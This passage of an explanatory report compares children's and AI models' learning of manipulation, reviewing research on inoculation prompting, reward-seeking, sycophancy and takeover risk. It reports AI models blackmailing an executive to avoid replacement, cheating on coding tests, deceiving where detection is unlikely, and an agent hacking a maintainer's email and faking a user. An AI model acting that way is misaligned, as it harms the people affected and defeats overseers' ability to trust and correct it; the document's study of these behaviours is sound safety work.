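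A child applauded for shouting in a school play has little reason to start shouting at home. Inoculation prompting similarly tries to keep a model from carrying unwanted behaviour from training into other situations. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour or describes it as acceptable, and later removes the instruction. Because the model responds partly to the instruction, training can strengthen the behaviour when the instruction is present without strengthening it as much otherwise.

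Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings where models learned from flawed examples. In one, a small model learned to praise users for correct solutions to maths problems. Because the users in its training were always right, it also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Telling it during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. But replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made the method much less effective.

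Those models imitated examples, but reinforcement learning has produced similar results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time while an added instruction was present during training, and hardly ever after the researchers removed it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, confirmed Anthropic's finding that such instructions can stop learned cheating from spreading to other misconduct. They also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit, so the method may not work for every model.

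Jose and Stastny then tried to give a model the same message in advance, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a way to help developers find flaws. The model's answers became favourable to such cheating, even under challenge. But when it later learned to cheat through reward, it misbehaved more widely than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to how later rewards will affect it.

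Misconduct can also return when a situation resembles training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they gave the model the same instruction and asked about other subjects, 11.6% of its answers were harmful if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Reinforcement learning normally uses a model's own answers, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. In some of their other experiments, harmless instructions with similar wording, or even the opposite meaning, also brought the misconduct back.

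*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair, in which researchers put the instruction back and train the model to answer as it would without the instruction. This targets a trigger that the developers know because they wrote it. Preparing for an ordinary phrase that happens to resemble the instruction is harder.

A related method is to tell the model how reliable its rater is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, rewarded a model for agreeing with users' answers to simple sums, and labelled each training example with how suggestible the rater was. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for a rater who could not be swayed. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Randomly shuffled labels gave no improvement, so the model was using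 the meaning of the labels.

Only six of the nine training runs succeeded, and the models from the other three remained sycophantic. The method also teaches a model to adapt to its rater's weaknesses. A model that behaves well when the label describes a strict rater becomes more sycophantic when the label describes a lenient one, so developers would have to make sure that nothing in ordinary use suggested a lenient rater.

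### Teaching reasons along with behaviour

Developers can also try to teach a model why it should not manipulate people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a model as an AI agent in fictional workplaces where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. It did one of these things in 22% of cases. Training on thousands of examples in which an assistant passed up similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

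Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma worked as well as training on the largest set of workplace examples, with about 1/28 of the text. This is better evidence of general learning, because the model had not practised the situations in the test.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles and the reasons for them, then on examples of good behaviour. Misconduct in similar workplace tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone produced nearly as large a reduction.

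Explaining the reasons for rules also made models less likely to reinterpret them to justify harm. One model that had learned only a list of rules reinterpreted its safety policies this way in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This is encouraging because the therapy model of Williams and colleagues justified its harmful advice in much the same way, by appealing to the user's well-being.

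Documents worked here but failed for Jose and Stastny, probably because theirs contradicted the model's existing association between cheating and bad character, and the later training rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards when training encourages this. Reasons can help a model in situations its training did not cover, but they are a doubtful defence against a reward that keeps reinforcing manipulation.

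### Does punishing misconduct teach honesty?

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that most of these remedies share a basic flaw. Nearly all reward functions depend only on a system's visible actions and their results, so a penalty for lying penalises only the lies that someone detects. If detection is imperfect, training rewards "follow the rules" only some of the time, but consistently rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable system to end up with the second motive. He is mainly concerned with future AI that learns as the human brain does, but he thinks the argument would also apply to language models whose abilities came mostly from reinforcement learning.

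Suppose that an honest answer earns a reward of 0.5, an undetected deception earns 1, and a detected one earns −1. The developer detects 90% of deceptions in half of all situations and 10% in the other half. A system that is always honest averages 0.5, one that always deceives averages 0, and one that deceives only where detection is unlikely averages 0.65. The developer would see this last system behave honestly wherever the checks were good.

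One way to train against manipulation is to stage temptations and punish the system when it gives in. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which attempts fail, but would still leave if the guards were gone and the door was open. Others hope that training will favour honesty without exceptions because that is the simpler rule. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning systems already handle rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

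Critics of the argument point out that overseers need only be good enough that the system cannot systematically exploit them. The example supports them, because deception is worthwhile only where the chance of detection is below 25%, so a developer who could raise it to 30% everywhere would remove the incentive. Byrnes accepts that better oversight, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, could limit how far a system drifts towards misconduct. But he thinks the system would still want to break the rules if it were sure of not being caught. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a system only has to behave well or must also have no wish to behave badly.

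Myopic training would remove much of the incentive for long-term schemes. Byrnes rejects it mainly because he expects it to make systems less capable. He also worries that a system trained for short-term goals could acquire long-term ones by accident, but after criticism he agreed that this is only a possibility.

Byrnes says today's chatbots don't scheme in this way because training on human ratings is too weak and too focused on the short term to produce such behaviour. He sees more promise in rewards that also depend on a system's internal workings. One critic objected that a capable system might learn to fake those internal signs too, and Byrnes partly agreed.

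The booking experiment fits his argument, since filtering out lies led to a tactic the filter missed. It does not show that the model wanted to avoid detection, because rewarding whatever passed the filter would have the same effect. The results on teaching reasons count somewhat against his pessimism about current models, since good behaviour carried over to situations unlike those in training. Nobody has shown that this good behaviour would survive strong, prolonged reward for undetected deception.

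### Choosing an order

It makes sense to fix the reward first, because if it still favours manipulation, every other remedy has to work against it. Teaching reasons comes next, since it can help in situations nobody anticipated. Inoculation is most useful for flaws that developers know about but cannot fix. Filtering can supplement these methods. Myopic training comes last because of its drawbacks, unless the system carries out long tasks that overseers cannot follow.

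| Order | Remedy | Result that would show it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let raters see errors and later results, and give less weight to instant approval | Compared with a copy trained on the old reward, the model admits more failures and manipulates susceptible users less |
| 2 | Penalise any remaining bias towards agreement | Independent human judges find no increase in agreement with false claims and no loss of agreement with true ones |
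| 3 | Teach the reasons for honest behaviour | Misconduct falls in unfamiliar situations and stays low after reinforcement learning |
| 4 | Use inoculation prompts for known flaws | Misconduct stays low without the instruction, with similar or opposite instructions, and in formats that resemble training |
| 5 | Filter the training examples | The blocked tactic declines and no subtler one replaces it |
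| 6 | Train myopically, with approval that does not depend on outcomes | Independent checks find better work, even if the measured reward is lower |

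## What carries over from children to AI agents, and what does not

Several remedies for AI training resemble what parents do. Parents stop falling for a faked stomach ache, praise a child who owns up, and explain why lying is wrong. Whether developers can rely on these parallels depends on how similar AI agents and children are as learners.

### Two kinds of learner

Reward strengthens successful tactics in both children and AI agents, and the same kind of experiment can show this effect in each. But they learn in very different circumstances.

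| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Crying, anger and attachment, before anyone rewards them | Knowledge of human text, including much manipulation |
| Source of reward | A few people who know the child | Raters, users, reward models or programs |
| Does that source change in response? | Yes, relief teaches a parent to give in | A reward model usually stays fixed during a round of training |
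| Who meets the learned tactic | Mainly one family and school | Possibly hundreds of millions of users |
| Learning afterwards | Continues with every encounter | Usually stops at release until the developer trains the model again |

A toddler has to discover most manipulative tactics, but a language model's training text already describes them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a model predicts human writing better if it represents people's emotional states, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. For the same reason, it probably learns how flatterers and blackmailers behave. A sophisticated tactic is therefore weaker evidence of a long history of being rewarded for manipulation in a model than in a toddler.

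Children and AI models may differ less in how many chances they get to learn than one would expect. In the families of aggressive children that Patterson studied, someone intruded on the child every three minutes. At that rate, a boy who spends five waking hours a day with his family has about 36,500 chances a year to find out what shouting achieves. Williams and colleagues used about 128,000 starting prompts to train their models on simulated users. However, a model learns what works on many users, or on any group of them it can recognise, rather than on a handful of people as the boy does.

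The coercive cycle does not carry over well to AI agents. If relief trains the parent in the shop to give in to 95% of screams instead of 50%, the contingency rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and the child learns two and a half times as fast. A fixed reward model does not become more lenient in response to a chatbot's behaviour. Something closer to the cycle could develop over months if flattery keeps users coming back and the developer trains the next version on their ratings.

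A model's tactic can also reach far more people than a child's. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even if only 2% of them had been susceptible to some tactic, it could have affected 10 million people. However, OpenAI restored the old version in about a day, whereas the parents of the boy who screamed at bedtime twice had to ignore his screaming until it stopped. Users cannot stop a model's flattery by ignoring it, because a released model does not ordinarily learn from being ignored.

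### Does reward become the goal?

Researchers disagree about how reward changes a trained system. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, but need not become a goal itself. For example, when someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the pleasure strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward mainly if the person was already having them.

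Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people avoid addictive drugs that would change what they care about.

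Turner argues that training need not produce systems that want reward, even though it favours whichever system gets the most. His reason is that training equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a program earns reward only by reaching a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

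Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He expects a system that understands the world well to get more reward by doing whatever it thinks will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour systems that aim for reward. He also considers people weak evidence, because human brains do much besides learning from reward. Steven Byrnes replied that a system might come to value the task early on, while completing it still matched what was rewarded, and then deliberately avoid situations where the two differed. Lukas Finnveden objected that what human raters reward nearly always differs slightly from completing the task, so a system can almost always get a little more reward by thinking about the rater.

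The effect of such a small difference depends on how strong the training is. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of a model's answers come from reasoning about the rater, and that these earn 0.02 more reward than the rest. In the idealised formula for reward training, where β represents the strength of training, their share rises to only 1.5% when β is 20, but to about 36% when β is 200. Finnveden's point is therefore most worrying for long, intensive training.

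Turner limited the argument to a family of methods that includes the policy gradient, and had not yet analysed language models that later receive reinforcement learning. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so they can have thoughts about reward that the training strengthens. A toddler who gets a sweet for screaming does not understand reinforcement, and so cannot act on that understanding.

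### What happens when the reward changes

The competing views make different predictions about a system that learns that its grader now rewards the opposite behaviour.

| What reward left behind | Behaviour after the system learns of the change |
|---|---|
| A habit | Continues until new training weakens it |
| A goal that used to go along with reward, such as finishing the task | Continues as long as it serves that goal |
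| Reward as an aim | Switches at once, before any new training |

A parent could try something similar by announcing that from now on only polite requests will bring sweets. A child who believes this and has been screaming to get sweets should ask politely on the next visit, while a child who screams from habit will probably continue for a while. The test fails if the child does not believe the parent.

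Models can be suspicious too, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed by training them on invented articles and textbooks. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward one style of Python code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different style. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does, so rates of 70% and 30% would give a gap of 40 percentage points.

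The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gap stayed near zero, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

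The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed graders rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The late version's decision to keep or break this promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the job, much more than the early version's did.

To check the method, the researchers tried it on a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model showed a much smaller increase, which matched its trainers' impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

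These results are good evidence against the idea that reward leaves only habits in a capable model, since the model's behaviour changed to match when researchers changed its beliefs about the grader. They are less clear evidence against the view of Turner, who defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. One late version of o3 came close to meeting this definition when a user asked for a random odd number, a stray note indicated that the grader wanted even ones, and the model answered 4. But the method cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

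Turner also distinguishes seeking reward from finding an unintended way to pass a test. Most observed cheating involves the latter. In the experiment by Denison and colleagues that began with flattery, a model altered its own reward in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

### Do parents succeed because they understand children?

Parents can reward a toddler with stickers for using the potty without raising an adult who cares mainly about stickers. Some alignment researchers conclude that a training reward need not be safe to pursue without limit. In their view, parents succeed partly because they understand children's inductive biases, meaning what children tend to learn from a given experience. Early guidance can also keep a child away from later dangers such as heavy drug use. Developers do not understand AI comparably well, so these researchers want a theory of what training tends to produce.

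Critics doubt that parents' understanding of their children explains much about how the children turn out. Children copy adults who are not paying attention to them, and their genes and surroundings shape them in ways that nobody plans. One critic guesses that paying parents to raise children who love the piano might increase the proportion who do from 3% to 35%, a real effect but far from control. A defender of the analogy replies that parents use their understanding without noticing it. For example, a parent who sees a son scowl while agreeing to tidy his room for snacks can predict that he will not tidy it once the snacks stop. But the defender accepts that deliberate parenting may not be the main influence.

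The research on difficult behaviour supports the critics. Even adults who know a child well often misjudge what rewards the child's screaming. If children mostly turn out well because of dispositions that their parents did not design, the analogy gives developers little reason to expect the same of language models, since nobody has shown that a language model has similar dispositions. Developers do have some advantages over parents. They choose the learner's reward and its early "experience", and they can train a second copy differently to compare the results.

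A more pessimistic view is that rewarding behaviour cannot teach an AI system to care about people. A father of three who holds this view compares chatbots trained on human ratings to narcissists, who want to be liked but do not love anyone. Many motives could produce the behaviour that raters reward, so he thinks training is very unlikely to result in genuine care.

He is right that behaviour alone can leave the motive uncertain, and the o3 results show why this matters. But he credits evolution with producing parental love, which counts against the claim that selection can never produce care. He replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction over generations, not for behaviour that impressed a judge. Others point out that researchers can inspect a model's reasoning and internal activity, which gives them more evidence than behaviour alone.

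### Distress-like output

Some language models produce text that resembles emotional dysregulation. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models puzzles and questions, some of them impossible, and rejected their answers over several turns. Another model scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10.

More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 27B reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Some of Gemma 27B's responses turned into capital letters and crying emojis.

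The rejections came regardless of what the model wrote, so expressing distress gained it nothing. If a child's outburst persisted under such conditions, that would be evidence against its being a learned tactic, since a learned tactic should fade when it stops working. This reasoning fails for a model that is not learning during the test, because a habit from training would not fade however long the test lasted.

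Comparing stages of training is more informative. Models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families expressed distress at similar rates before they learned to act as assistants. Later training raised the rate in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues could not see how Google trained Gemma, so they do not know which part of the later training caused the increase or whether that part rewarded distress.

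The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer calm responses, using only 280 pairs of examples. The proportion of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. But when they had the model continue an already extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. The distressed text probably helps sustain the distress, because the model processes it again with each new word. A user could end the episode by starting a new conversation, which a parent cannot do with a child.

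### Emotion-like patterns that change behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. To find a pattern for each emotion, they subtracted the average activity across all emotions from the activity for that emotion. They could then measure these patterns in other situations, or add them to the model's activity, which researchers call steering.

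In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised this to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced it to zero.

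Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that moderate anger also increased blackmail. With strong anger, the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. This resembles a child having an outburst and losing what they wanted as a result.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The desperation pattern strengthened with each failure and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Adding the pattern made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so calm text does not reliably show what is happening inside a model.

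These experiments show that a model can become more coercive without any change in its reward, just as frustration made Mia scream more when screaming gained her nothing. They do not show that the model has emotions in the human sense. Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, argue that an emotion temporarily reorganises a person's attention, motivation and how quickly they decide, and that the Anthropic study did not find this. They think the patterns represent the concepts of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found that the patterns mostly reflect the current passage, not a lasting mood.

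*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the emotion patterns track situations, such as running out of options, which people happen to describe in emotional language. This would explain why "desperation" drops as soon as the model finds any way forward, including cheating. It would also fit results from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which patterns for positive emotions increased destructive actions. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion patterns in cases where that model hid its misconduct. If they stay flat while patterns linked to concealment are active, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

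On either interpretation, something inside the model plays part of the role that emotion plays in a child's outburst. Anthropic states that its findings do not show whether the model feels anything.

### Is "manipulative" the right word?

Calling a two-year-old manipulative for screaming in a shop is misleading. The child is not hiding anything, and the word sounds like a judgement of character, when the behaviour may largely reflect how adults have responded to it. The word fits the booking assistant better, but using it does not mean that the assistant planned to deceive anyone.

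The o3 experiment tests foresight better than a model's own explanations do. Just as a child's lie looks planned when it changes with what the listener knows, a model's dishonesty looks planned when it changes with what the model predicts the grader will reward. By that standard, the late version of o3 had more of what people mean by intent than the one-number learner did.

Whether the behaviour comes from habit or foresight often matters little for prevention. In either case, a parent should stop rewarding screams, and a developer should stop rewarding false reports. The main exception is a system that adapts to its grader, because it may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Its developers need to change what it believes about the grader during tests, or check its behaviour where it expects no grading.

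Responsibility depends largely on foresight and choice. A toddler has little of either, and a tired parent who gives in is also responding to a reward. A company training an AI agent has far more of both, because it chooses the reward, can test the agent before release, and can read published experiments in which similar rewards produced deception.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him warning that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's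 estimate for the coming year.

Part of the argument is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that systems are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's example from a test of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request.

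The fake user is a clear case of manipulation, but it does not show which reward, if any, produced it. Training is unlikely to have rewarded faking a user specifically. It may have rewarded finishing difficult tasks by any means that worked, and the model could have learned the tactic from human text. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that successful cheating during training reinforces further cheating, and that models may cheat more severely when easier routes are blocked.

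Turner's position supports a more sceptical reading. Exploiting a flawed test does not prove that a system wants reward, let alone power, and he rejects the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers by definition. The o3 results weaken this argument but do not refute it, because writing code to satisfy a grader is far less than seizing control. The evidence that trained systems game their grading is strong, but Christiano's probabilities also depend on how fast AI improves and how governments respond, which experiments on reward cannot settle.

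In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke alongside him in Toronto, compared the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. This reverses the usual analogy, in which the human rater is the parent and the AI is the child. A parent can often see through a three-year-old's fake stomach ache, but a rater who understands less than the system may keep rewarding its tricks.
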